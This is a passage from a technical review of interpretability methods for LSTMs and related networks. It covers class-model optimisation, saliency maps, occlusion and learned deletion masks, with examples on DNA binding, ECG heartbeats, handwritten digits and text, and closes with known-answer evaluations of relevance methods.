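| Class models that match, of 57 | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| Saliency maps that match, of 500 | 243.9 | 138.6 | 168.1 |
| Temporal output scores that match, of 500 | not applicable | 53.5 | 113.2 |
| First-layer filters that match, of 500 | 173.4 | not applicable | 74.2 |

The class model row counts proteins, because there is one class model per protein. The rows below it count binding test sequences, averaged over the 57 proteins. For those rows, Lanchantin and colleagues extracted nine letters from each sequence, choosing those with the highest total saliency, those where the prediction moved most strongly from non-binding to binding, or those with the strongest response from a first-layer filter.

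The LSTM's class models matched the known motif for 19% of the proteins, compared with 33% for the convolutional network's. The convolutional class models also looked clearer than those from the recurrent networks. They were concise and often resembled the known motif. The hybrid's class model for the protein GATA1 had recognisable fragments, such as "AT" followed by "TC".

But the LSTM's shortfall does not seem limited to class models. It had 58% as many matches as the convolutional network when both used class models and 57% as many when both used saliency maps, and its weaker predictions could explain both results. With only 57 proteins, the difference between 11 and 13 means little.

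A match also requires the network to rely on the known motif. The hybrid predicted binding best, yet it had fewer matches than the convolutional network on every measure applied to both. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the hybrid also uses relationships between motifs. They show a sequence that binds the protein NFYB but contains no clear JASPAR motif, and only the hybrid classified it correctly. If a network uses such evidence, a faithful class model of it might well not match a known motif, so the counts measure agreement with biologists rather than faithfulness.

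It is not entirely clear what Lanchantin and colleagues optimised. Their printed objective uses the softmax probability instead of the score, and it adds the penalty that Simonyan and colleagues subtract. With a positive $\lambda$ this objective has no maximum, because the probability can't exceed 1 while the squared size of the input can grow without limit. The plus sign is probably a misprint, but the same formula appears in *Deep Motif*, an earlier paper by Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016).

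The earlier paper reports 36 matches out of 57, but this count is not comparable with the 19 in the table. The earlier paper used a different convolutional network and compared only the most informative stretch of each class model with the known motif. It also accepted matches with a q-value up to 0.5, a threshold at which about half of the matches could be due to chance.

### Which causes have evidence behind them?

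Gradients too weak to shape the early positions are unlikely to be the main cause in either LSTM trial, because both networks averaged over all positions. Suppose a memory keeps 90% of its value at each step and the readout averages 216 states. An early input affects many of those states, by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which adds up to about 10. The last input affects only one state, so the derivative is smallest at the end of the sequence. A trained LSTM is more complicated, and neither trial measured the gradients during optimisation.

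Another possible explanation is that the pattern can occur anywhere in the input. If a network responds to a motif at any position, the optimiser can raise the score by adding copies, and nothing determines where they should start. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* optimised DNA inputs in this way and obtained randomly repeated sequences, so the effect can occur without an LSTM. Variable position probably matters less for handwritten digits, which are centred in their frames. Neither LSTM trial tested this explanation by comparing shifted examples with aligned ones.

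The penalty does not depend on the order of the readings, which may matter more. Shuffling the readings of a heartbeat leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so the penalty does not favour a smooth trace over a jagged one. Yoshimura, Maekawa and Hara applied the image method directly to networks that recognise activities from acceleration signals, and got signals full of noise and abnormal values. They proposed a penalty better suited to acceleration signals. In an image network, each filter responds to several neighbouring pixels together, which may provide some of the structure that the penalty does not.

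Discrete inputs add another difficulty, since a DNA class model can contain 0.4 of an A and 0.3 of a G at the same position. *Predicting enhancers with deep convolutional neural networks* calls it "a little weird" to train a network on zeros and ones and then optimise its input over continuous values. The four values at each position also need not add up to 1, as they always do in real DNA, so the optimiser can raise the score by increasing all four together. Any shift common to the four derivatives therefore directly affects the class model, even though it is arbitrary for real DNA.

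### Class models made of real words

In *An Integrative Approach to Visualizing Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lopes (2020) used an LSTM that classified 84.6% of film reviews correctly, and optimised the embedding of a single word to make its prediction as positive as possible. The LSTM classified the resulting vector as positive with 98% confidence, but the vector did not correspond to any word.

Many of the ten closest words were film ratings, including both good ones and bad ones, such as 3/10. Embeddings of this kind place words from similar contexts close together, so good and bad ratings can be neighbours. The neighbours therefore do not show whether the vector represents praise or ratings in general. A one-word input also does not show what the LSTM does across positions.

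Lopes also ran every word in the vocabulary through the network, which avoids invented vectors by searching only real words. This is feasible for single words, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{20}$ possible five-word phrases.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, measured how far optimised embeddings lie from those of real words. They trained gated recurrent networks on 566,435 photograph captions to predict the next word and to predict features of the photograph, the same two tasks Kádár and colleagues used. They then optimised five-word inputs to activate chosen units. When the embeddings could vary freely, the average cosine between an optimised embedding and the nearest real one was 0.24. Replacing each vector with its nearest word therefore produces a very different input.

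Their remedy is to optimise the choice of word instead. Each position has a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into weights $p_v$ that add up to 1. The network receives the embeddings blended in those proportions. A blend of many words is still unlike anything in the training data, so Poerner and colleagues use a version called the Gumbel softmax:

$$\tilde p_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\log p_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

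Here $g_v$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls gradually during optimisation. Suppose two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the noise, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to 0.98 and 0.02, so the network receives something close to a single real word. With the noise, the second word still gets the larger weight in 40% of draws, which keeps the search from settling on one word too early.

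The phrases found this way activated the units more strongly than the best phrases in the captions. Optimising embeddings, or using a softmax without the noise, produced weaker activations than the caption search. For one unit in the photograph network, the best caption phrase, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", gave an activation of 48.4, while the optimised phrase, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", gave 64.5.

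The optimised phrases for the photograph network rarely contained words like "a" and "and". These words occur in the phrases found by searching captions because people use them when writing captions, and the network seems to ignore them. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the caption search found only horse racing, while the optimised phrase mixed horses with motorcycles.

Higher activation is a fair test of the optimiser, but a phrase can activate a unit strongly and still describe it poorly. For example, "fangs" seems out of place among words about pizza. Poerner and colleagues also tested individual units and groups of units, not the classes of an LSTM. The method should work for classes too, since a class score also has a gradient, and it would suit DNA, where each position has only four options.

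### Smoother signals for sensors

Sensor readings don't need to be restricted to a vocabulary, but the optimisation does need to favour realistic signals. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) does this for a convolutional network that reads electrical recordings of the brain, by penalising differences between neighbouring values and the sum of the absolute values, and by shifting the input randomly during optimisation. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby mention a remedy, generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic examples while another learns to detect fakes.

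Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, combine several such preferences in a method they call Sequence Dreaming. For a series of $T$ readings, it minimises

$$\frac{|S_c(x) - S^*|^2}{|S^*|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \|x\|_\alpha^\alpha + \lambda_\beta \sum_t |x_{t+1} - x_t|^\beta + \frac{\lambda_{sm}}{T-1}\sum_t |x_{t+1} - x_t|$$

The first term moves the score towards a chosen value $S^*$ instead of maximising it, so the optimisation no longer favours extreme scores. The second keeps the values within a reasonable range, and the last two penalise jumps between neighbouring readings. The method also blurs the series, limits its values and adds random noise when progress stalls. It usually starts from a real example whose activations are close to the average for the data.

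Schlegel and colleagues tested Sequence Dreaming on a convolutional network that detects engine faults from 500 readings with 95% accuracy. They measured how far the activations for each generated series lay from those for the training data, in standard deviations and allowing for correlations. The furthest training examples lay at 5.2 for one class and 4.6 for the other. Gradient ascent without the penalties produced series at 13.9 and 137.7, even with some smoothing. Sequence Dreaming, aimed at the centre of each class, produced series at 1.6 and 1.3.

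This success is partly due to the method's design, which explicitly steers the score towards a chosen value. The same generated series lay more than 50 million from the training data when distance was measured on the readings themselves, while no training series lay further than 56. The larger number exaggerates the problem, because even a slight jitter counts as an enormous distance where neighbouring readings are nearly identical in the training data. Schlegel and colleagues themselves doubt that the measure suits raw series. An alternative by Ellis and colleagues changes the frequencies in a series instead of its readings. It came much closer, at 54 for one of the two classes, but it introduced periodic patterns.

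A convolutional network also produced unrealistic series under weak constraints, so recurrence alone is less likely to have caused the failure on heartbeats. Applying the stronger constraints to the heartbeat LSTM would test this more directly, but a smoothness penalty and a real heartbeat as the starting point could produce a plausible trace whatever the network had learned. The same procedure could be run on an LSTM with random weights as a control. If its traces looked just as plausible, the realism would come from the constraints.

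## What did the methods find in heartbeats and handwritten digits?

The class models that came out as noise were part of a larger study. In *What does an LSTM look for in classifying heartbeats?*, Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017) also tried derivatives, occlusion, temporal output scores and a learned mask. They used intensive care records as well as heartbeats and digits. They published the study under three titles between May 2017 and June 2018, changing both the network and how they tested it.

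### From 98.5% to 80.3%

The heartbeats come from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a set of 48 half-hour ECG recordings in which cardiologists labelled every beat. The LSTM reads each beat as 216 voltages, one at a time, and assigns it to one of four classes: normal beats; paced beats, which a pacemaker triggers; premature ventricular contractions; and right bundle branch block beats, in which the electrical signal reaches the heart's lower right chamber late.

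| | First version, May 2017 | Last version, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Mean of all states | Last state only |
| Patients | Not separated between training and test | 33 for training, 5 for validation, 9 for testing |
| Accuracy on heartbeats | 98.5% | 80.3% |

The change of split probably accounts for much of the drop. One patient's beats look alike, and a patient with a pacemaker may have thousands of paced beats. If some of those beats are in the training set and the rest are in the test set, the network can succeed by recognising the patient. A test on new patients removes that shortcut and measures the performance a hospital needs to know about. But the readout changed at the same time, so comparing the two accuracies doesn't isolate the effect of the split.

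The test set is also small, with only nine people. If each contributed the same number of beats, misclassifying every beat from one person would lower the score by 11 percentage points, which is more than half of the gap between the network's score and 100%.

The mixture of classes is another reason for caution about the LSTM's accuracy of 80.3%. *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (Beck and John, 2025) used the same database, and 78% of its validation beats from these four classes were normal. A program that called every one of those beats normal would be right 78% of the time. The nine test patients may have had a different mixture, but the accuracy does not by itself show that the LSTM had learned much about the rarer classes.

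This affects how to interpret the maps, because a map can only show what a particular network does. If the first LSTM had learned to recognise patients, a faithful map would mark whatever distinguishes one person's trace from another's, which would puzzle a cardiologist with good reason. The last LSTM had less opportunity to learn such shortcuts, but it made many more mistakes.

### Derivatives were the hardest to read

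The derivative maps were the least readable under both readouts. The mean readout gives early readings a short path to the score, so fading probably doesn't fully explain why the maps were hard to read.

With the last-state readout, fading could well have contributed. Beck and John also use beats of 216 readings, running from 200 milliseconds before the main spike to 400 milliseconds after it, so 144 readings follow the spike. If van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's beats had a similar layout, a forget gate of 0.95 would shrink the derivative to 0.06% of its original size by the time it reached the spike, and a gate of 0.99 would shrink it to 24%.

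Both readouts also rely on derivatives, which describe what happens when one reading changes while its neighbours stay the same. In the filtered ECG, a reading never changes alone. The recordings have 360 readings per second and the filter removes frequencies above 45 Hz, so even the fastest remaining wave takes eight readings to complete a cycle. Training therefore does little to ensure that the LSTM responds sensibly to a change in a single reading.

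Suppose the score's derivatives with respect to four neighbouring readings are 0.5, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.4. A map of their absolute values marks all four readings strongly. But if all four rise by 0.1, as they might in a real beat, the score changes by only 0.02 because the effects nearly cancel. A saliency map can therefore look speckled even where the network responds weakly to realistic changes.

The derivative maps were better on the intensive-care records, which are shorter sequences. This fits the idea that length is a problem, but those records also differ from heartbeats in what they measure and how smoothly the values change. Truncating the heartbeats, or recording them at a lower rate, would have tested the effect of length separately.

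### A digit that became its own negative

The occlusion maps depended on the width of the window and the replacement value. In one digit map, the background was marked and the strokes were left blank.

The choice of replacement value can be almost enough on its own to make a digit's outline appear in an occlusion map. Suppose ink has the value 1 and background the value 0. Covering a pixel with 0 changes the input only where there is ink, so only the strokes can affect the score. Covering it with 1 changes only the background, so the strokes are blank in the map. A value of 0.5 changes both by the same amount. The outline can therefore come from the input itself, whether or not the LSTM has learned anything about the digit's shape.

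The rescaling described earlier could also reverse a map. If covering the strokes raises the class score, the strokes get the lowest values and the background looks important by comparison. Printing the score changes before rescaling would distinguish these two explanations.

The width of the occlusion window causes different problems on the two datasets. An LSTM that reads a digit row by row receives vertically adjacent pixels 28 positions apart, so a window of consecutive pixels covers part of a horizontal strip. The window can hide a short horizontal stroke completely but hides only a slice of a vertical one.

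A window of 25 readings covers about 70 milliseconds of a heartbeat. In complete right bundle branch block, the main spike lasts more than 120 milliseconds, or 43 readings, so the window can't cover all of it. A wider window could, but it would also hide neighbouring waves when it covered only part of the spike.

### Late switches in the temporal output scores

The temporal output scores were often uninformative for a different reason. The prediction frequently stayed on the wrong class for most of the sequence and switched to the right one only at the very end.

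The last few readings did not necessarily decide the class, since the evidence may have arrived long before them. With a last-state readout, training compares only the prediction after the final reading with the correct label, so the LSTM doesn't have to produce a sensible score before then. Suppose a memory unit already holds 2.0 and its output gate is 0.05, so its hidden state is 0.05. If the gate opens to 0.9 at the final position, the hidden state jumps to 0.87 without any change in the memory.

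If the readout instead averages the states, a late switch means that the two classes already had almost equal scores. The $n$-th state changes the running average by $(h_n - \bar{h}_{n-1})/n$, and hidden-state values lie between −1 and 1, so the last of 216 readings can change each average by less than 0.01. Plotting the gap between the scores would be more informative than noting when it crosses zero.

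### The deletion game

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby preferred a method from image research. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used an optimiser to search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score most, so that they could avoid testing fixed patches one at a time. They called this the deletion game.

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 at every position. A 1 keeps the reading, a 0 replaces it, and a value in between mixes the two. With a replacement value $k$, the altered reading is

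$$\tilde{x}_t = m_t x_t + (1-m_t)k$$

For a sequence, the optimiser then minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_t |1-m_t| + \lambda_2\sum_t |m_{t+1}-m_t|^\beta + S_c(\tilde{x})$$

The first term grows with the amount deleted, so it keeps the mask small. The second penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth stretches over isolated points. The third is the class score for the altered sequence. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the first and second terms, and $\beta$ sets how much more heavily the second term penalises large jumps than small ones.

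The network's weights stay fixed while a backward pass supplies the derivative of the score with respect to each mask value:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial m_t} = (x_t-k)\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \tilde{x}_t}$$

When the replacement value is zero and nothing has been deleted yet, this is gradient times input. The learned mask is therefore partly a gradient method, although it recomputes the gradient after each small deletion instead of relying on a single one. An early reading is still deleted only if its gradient is large enough to outweigh the penalty for deleting it.

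The result can depend heavily on $\lambda_1$, as in the five-step memory with input (3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). At the start, fading the first input lowers the score at a rate of only 0.056, because the tanh has saturated. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1, the penalty for fading any input at first exceeds the drop in score, so the mask stays at 1 everywhere. Yet deleting the first input completely would lower the score by 0.524 for a penalty of 0.1. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.01, the mask starts to fall at both non-zero inputs. The best solution then deletes both and gives them equal importance, although the first accounts for far more of the score.

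### What changed in the LSTM version

Fong and Vedaldi warn that optimising their basic objective strongly tends to produce artefacts, small unnatural patterns that happen to confuse a network. In one photograph, the mask should have removed a pole but instead drew sharp shapes in the sky, and the image network stopped recognising the picture. The risk is greatest when the mask replaces a region with a constant or noise, which can create hard edges, and lower when it blurs the region.

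They took two precautions besides the smoothness penalty. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarged it eightfold, which limits fine patterns. They also shifted the mask at random by up to three pixels at each step, so that a pattern had to work in several places. The LSTM version kept only the smoothness penalty.

The two studies also used different settings for Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 steps with a step size of 0.1. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby started with every mask value at 1 and took 500 steps with a step size of 0.001.

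When a gradient is steady, Adam changes a mask value by about the step size each time, so 500 steps would lower it from 1 to about 0.5, leaving the reading halfway to its replacement. A gradient that grows during the optimisation could lower the value further. Still, the LSTM masks may often show the effect of weakening a stretch of the heartbeat rather than removing it, and the two effects can differ in a saturated network.

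Adam also makes the depth of a mask harder to interpret. It divides by the gradient's size, so the mask values for a reading with a strong steady effect and one with a weak steady effect can change at nearly the same speed. Both may end near 0.5 if the gain from masking each reading exceeds the deletion penalty. The smoothness penalty then blends each value with its neighbours, so a deeper mask at one position does not directly indicate a larger contribution.

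### The cardiologist's reading

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby had a cardiologist interpret the masks for each of the four classes, and concluded that the parts important to the LSTM's output agreed well with medical theory. The signs that theory predicts differ by class, and a deletion mask can reveal some of them much more easily than others.

| Class | Typical sign in the trace | Can deletion reveal it? |
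|---|---|---|
| Normal | A small P wave, then a narrow main spike and a rounded T wave | Yes, if removing a wave makes the beat look abnormal |
| Paced | A sharp peak from the pacemaker | Yes |
| Right bundle branch block | A wide main spike, often M-shaped, or a deep dip after it | Yes, though the width itself is a relation between readings |
| Premature ventricular contraction | A missing or inverted P wave | An inverted wave, yes, but not a missing one |

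A missing P wave is difficult for the mask to show because, as with the gap at the top of a 4, replacing a flat stretch with a flat line changes nothing. Even if an LSTM classified a contraction as premature entirely because no P wave came before it, the mask would have to leave that stretch blank or mark something else.

Beck and John found a possible example in a convolutional network trained on the same database. Their maps highlighted the pacemaker's peak for paced beats and the main spike for bundle branch blocks. For a premature ventricular contraction, both of the methods they compared highlighted a trough that a person would not use for the diagnosis. The network may have relied on the trough, or the methods may have been unable to mark an absence. The single beat shown is not enough to tell which. Beck and John also note that the maps varied between beats of the same class even when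 the network classified them correctly.

They had planned to use an LSTM, but removed its recurrent layers because these made the network harder to explain with their chosen methods. This lowered accuracy by about 1 to 2 percentage points. The resulting convolutional network reached 98.3% on validation beats from MIT-BIH, but only 73.5% when they added recordings from a second source. Heartbeat classifiers can therefore look much better on one collection than on a broader one, as the new split by patient also showed.

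### Why the comparison favours the mask

The last version of the heartbeat study also compares the methods by score reduction, which is how far the class score falls when each method's map is used to choose what to delete. The learned mask did best, which is unsurprising because the third term of its objective is the class score itself. The other methods don't adjust their maps to the test.

The result still shows that the optimiser works and that a joint search over many readings can find more damaging deletions than a sliding window. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which small change would alter a classification. But an artefact that confuses the LSTM would also reduce the score with very little deletion, so the measure can reward the failure that Fong and Vedaldi warn about.

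Fong and Vedaldi tested for this by simplifying their masks. For each of 5,000 photographs, they blurred the mask, turned it into a plain region with a sharp boundary, and deleted that region using a constant, noise or blur. The class probability still fell quickly with all three. For the heartbeat LSTM, one could similarly learn the mask using zeros as the replacement value, then measure how much the probability falls with other values. One could also shift the mask by a few readings and check whether the probability still falls.

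They also tested the mask on the pointing game, a measure they had not optimised it for. A method succeeds in this game if the highest point on its map lies on the named object in a photograph.

| Method | Success in the pointing game |
|---|---|
| Centre of the photograph | 27.9% |
| Gradient saliency | 36.4% |
| Learned mask | 37.5% |
| Occlusion | 44.5% |
| Occlusion with blurred circles | 45.4% |
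| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 51.0% |

At finding the object in a photograph, the learned mask did only slightly better than the gradient and worse than ordinary occlusion. The best method passes a signal for the class back through the network and subtracts what other classes would receive. Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their mask to excel at this task, because it looks for the smallest part that matters, which may lie outside the object. The ranking of the methods evidently depends on the question, and a win on score reduction does not carry over to finding the object.

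Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby introduced another bias by choosing $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ after looking at the resulting masks. If they kept the values that produced readable masks, a later observer was likely to find the masks readable too, so the cardiologist's agreement is partly a result of the selection. The agreement would be stronger evidence if they had fixed the settings on some patients and shown the cardiologist masks from others, mixed with masks from an untrained LSTM.

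Even a careful comparison with medical knowledge would not show that a map is faithful to the network. Fong and Vedaldi's mask marked a spoon, not the jar of sauce, in a photograph that an image network classified as "chocolate sauce". When they blurred the two objects separately, the spoon mattered more to the classification. The training photographs for chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars. A reviewer who judged the mask by common sense would have rejected it, even though it described the network correctly.

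Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby acknowledge that their masks were no longer interpretable when they covered several signals at once. Such masks have many more values to choose, and related signals can carry the same evidence, so deleting one of them may leave the score unchanged. A smoothness penalty over time also doesn't relate a stretch of one signal to the same moment in another. A mask that is easy to interpret on a single ECG lead may therefore be of limited use in intensive care, where doctors follow several measurements together.

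Later work has addressed some of the method's weaknesses. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the mask's area in advance, which removes the need to balance its size against the class score. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes versions for sequences.

### A tall wave attracts the map

A cardiologist's approval of a saliency map is particularly weak evidence when the important part of a heartbeat is also its tallest part. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this problem in *Beyond Local Inspection*. They trained a convolutional network for each of four heart conditions and applied 13 gradient-based methods. They used medical guidelines to mark the part of the heartbeat that matters for each condition, and cardiologists checked the marks. They then combined the maps from many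 beats and calculated the share of the positive values that fell inside the marked part.

In right bundle branch block, the main spike matters, which is the tallest part of the heartbeat trace. In ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, doctors instead look at the ST segment, a low stretch between the spike and the T wave.

| Map | Share on the right part, bundle branch block | Share on the right part, ischaemia |
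|---|---|---|
| Random values | 31.9% | 38.1% |
| Height of the trace alone | 60.7% | 35.1% |
| Gradient | 68.1% | 32.8% |
| Gradient times input | 90.0% | 47.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 96.2% | 29.0% |
| Gradient times the input's sign | 73.1% | 52.2% |

For bundle branch block, using the height of the trace as the relevance score puts almost twice as much relevance on the correct part of the heartbeat as random values do, even though this involves no network. Integrated gradients appear nearly perfect on bundle branch block but fall below chance on ischaemia. Gumpfer and colleagues conclude that bundle branch block cannot be used alone to test these methods.

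The method in the last row uses only the sign of each reading, not its size. This removes much of the preference for tall waves, and the method stays above chance on all four conditions. Plain gradients do not multiply by the input either, but they still miss the ST segment, so the preference for tall waves is only part of the problem.

Gumpfer and colleagues did not test learned masks or LSTMs, but the derivative used to update a learned mask contains the factor $(x_t-k)$, so it also favours tall waves when the replacement value $k$ is near zero. Three of the four classes in the heartbeat study have their best-known signs in or near the tallest part of the beat, if one counts the abnormal spike of a premature ventricular contraction. A mask that mainly followed the height of the signal could therefore have agreed quite well with the cardiologist. Comparing each mask with the heartbeat trace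 itself would be a simple control.

Gumpfer and colleagues also stress that high agreement with the guidelines doesn't prove faithfulness. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) makes the same point about ultrasound videos of the heart, because overlap only compares a map with an expert's drawing and doesn't test whether the network uses the marked regions. Two networks had similar overlaps, at 3.55 and 4.20 times chance, but differed clearly once the evaluation also measured the effect of removing the marked regions.

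### Few checks on recurrent heartbeat networks

Experts can also disagree about which parts of an ECG matter. In *Masked Training for Robust Arrhythmia Detection from Digitalized Multiple Layout ECG Images* (2025), two experienced cardiologists each picked the 20 patches of an ECG they considered most relevant to the diagnosis. On average, their choices overlapped by 41.8%, or about 8 patches out of 20. The LSTM study consulted only one cardiologist, and a second might have preferred different masks.

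No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared maps from a heartbeat LSTM with regions that cardiologists marked beforehand. The review *Advances in machine and deep learning for ECG beat classification* calls for this kind of comparison. It found that about 86% of the deep-learning studies it covered reported only predictive performance and did not examine explanations.

Studies that do show maps for recurrent networks check them only informally. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026) combines a convolutional network with an LSTM and shows maps for two beats. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations using their gradients. One map is concentrated on the main spike and the other extends to the waves after it. The paper takes this as confirmation that the network reasons in a physiologically consistent way. Two examples cannot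 support that conclusion, especially since a map that followed the height of the trace would also favour the spike.

*Enhancing cardiac disease prediction with explainable bidirectional LSTM* comes closest to a clinical check. It uses SHAP to label features on the ECG report, and a healthcare professional then checks every labelled report. SHAP estimates each input's contribution by averaging its effect across different combinations of other inputs. The professional can confirm that a tall T wave is present and medically relevant, but the LSTM might have classified the recording the same way without it. Testing this would require flattening the T wave and running the network again.

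## Which methods find the right positions when the answer is known?

Someone who compares two maps by eye can tell which looks more sensible, but not which marks what the network used. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example from a collection of newsgroup posts. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so it can help a network identify that topic. One method marked the name as relevant, but a human annotator who marked the relevant words did not. Judged against the annotator, the method made a mistake, although the network probably did use the name.

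In a known-answer test, researchers establish the right positions before running any method. They can confine the information about the class to chosen positions, as Ismail and colleagues did with blocks in random noise, or join pieces of text whose sources they know. However, a trained network may not use all of the informative positions. Researchers can set the network's weights by hand so that they know which positions it uses, but such a network may work quite differently from a trained one.

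### Two ways of dividing up the score

Many of these tests include methods that divide the class score among the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score at the output and passes it back through the network. Where a unit computes a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$, its inputs receive

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

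The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a unit adds 3 and −1 to get 2, and its relevance is 1, the two inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. Relevance passes through a squashing function unchanged. The values for all positions therefore add up to the class score, apart from what the biases and $\epsilon$ absorb.

An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals, and these products need their own relevance rule. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, they justify this with a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product can be zero only when the signal is zero. Other researchers split the relevance between the gate and the signal, either equally or in proportion to their values.

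The signal-only rule gives no relevance to words that act only through a gate. In the earlier example, it would give none to "but", which only lowered the forget gate, even though covering that word had the largest effect.

Trained networks may be less extreme. In a sentiment LSTM that Arras and colleagues examined, "not" had an average relevance of 2.5 for the negative class across 213 phrases like "not good", while "good" had −1.4. That network must have passed information about "not" through its signal routes as well as its gates.

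Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed for LSTMs, scores a word or a whole phrase. It splits every hidden state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes from the phrase alone and a part $\gamma_t$ that involves anything else. The phrase's score for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot \beta_T$. Splitting a squashing function between two inputs takes an average over both orders of adding them:

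$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

Relevance propagation and contextual decomposition both identify repeated evidence in the five-step memory. With the input (3, 0, 0, 3, 0), covering either 3 alone lowered the score by less than 0.04, but relevance propagation gave the two positions 0.42 and 0.58, and contextual decomposition gave them 0.49 and 0.51.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

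Arras and colleagues tested these methods on addition and subtraction. Each position in the input holds a pair of values, one of which is zero. The nonzero value is in the first slot at two random positions and in the second slot everywhere else. The LSTM has to add the two nonzero values in the first slot, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest.

An LSTM with a single hidden unit can learn either task. Arras and colleagues trained 50 such networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 positions and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The mean squared error was below 0.0001.

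A good method should put all its relevance on the two relevant positions. The relevance values there should also correlate perfectly with the numbers, with a correlation of −1 for the number being subtracted. The table gives the correlations for the earlier and later numbers, and the share of relevance on the two positions.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99, 98.3% |
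| Occlusion with zeros | 1.00, 1.00, 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69, 25.4% |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 1.00, 1.00, 99.9% | 0.99, −0.99, 99.3% |
| Relevance propagation, half each | 0.29, 0.51, 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29, 42.3% |
| Relevance propagation, in proportion | 0.01, 0.10, 18.1% | 0.03, −0.08, 15.0% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00, 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50, 49.4% |

Arras and colleagues left the plain gradient out of the table because it did badly. For addition, it does badly because the output rises by about the same amount when the first slot rises at any position, including positions where that slot is empty, so the derivative can't be used to identify the relevant positions.

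Occlusion and contextual decomposition fail on subtraction, which, unlike addition, requires the LSTM to retain which number came first. Arras and colleagues think occlusion fails because the network was trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and doesn't work properly when one is missing. This could explain errors at the two relevant positions, but not why about three quarters of occlusion's relevance fell on other positions, since covering those leaves both numbers in place.

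The replacement value is a more likely cause there. Every position in training had one non-zero value, and in the subtraction task that value was always between 0.5 and 1. The LSTM could have learned to hold its memory steady whenever the second slot was well above zero. Covering an irrelevant position with (0, 0) would then remove the signal to hold steady.

For contextual decomposition, Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates saturate, which makes its way of splitting them inaccurate.

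### Deleting words from sentences

In the same study, Arras and colleagues also deleted words from film-review sentences. They used the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had used for their saliency maps, which had an accuracy of 46.3% on five classes. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and removed up to three words from each. For sentences the network had classified correctly, they removed the most relevant words first and measured how far accuracy fell. For misclassified sentences, they first removed the words with the lowest relevance for the true class and measured how far accuracy rose.

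They scaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion measured by probability scores 100.

| Method | Correct sentences, most relevant first | Wrong sentences, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (squared norm) | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, by class score | 96 | 50 |
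| Occlusion, by probability | 100 | 100 |

Occlusion again has an advantage because it removes words, as the test does. Relevance propagation nearly matches it in the first column without that advantage. The squared norm does worse than random on the misclassified sentences because it has no sign, so its lowest values belong to words that hardly matter rather than words that count against the true class.

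This isn't a known-answer test, because nobody knew which words the LSTM used. It mainly shows that a method can do well on short reviews and still fail at subtraction. Contextual decomposition did both, perhaps because the sentiment of a short review is often close to the sum of the sentiments of its words. Some of the same researchers had proposed the winning rule in 2017, so results from other groups matter more in judging it.

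### What a correlation with word weights measures

Murdoch and colleagues also report correlations, but they correlated the scores that each method extracted from an LSTM with the weights of a logistic regression, not with known positions. The regression, which they trained, gives each word one fixed weight.

| Method | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
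| Occlusion of one word | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Cell decomposition, an earlier method, tracks what each position adds to the cell state and how much of that remains after the later forget gates. It ranks first on Yelp, so no method is consistently best, even by this measure.

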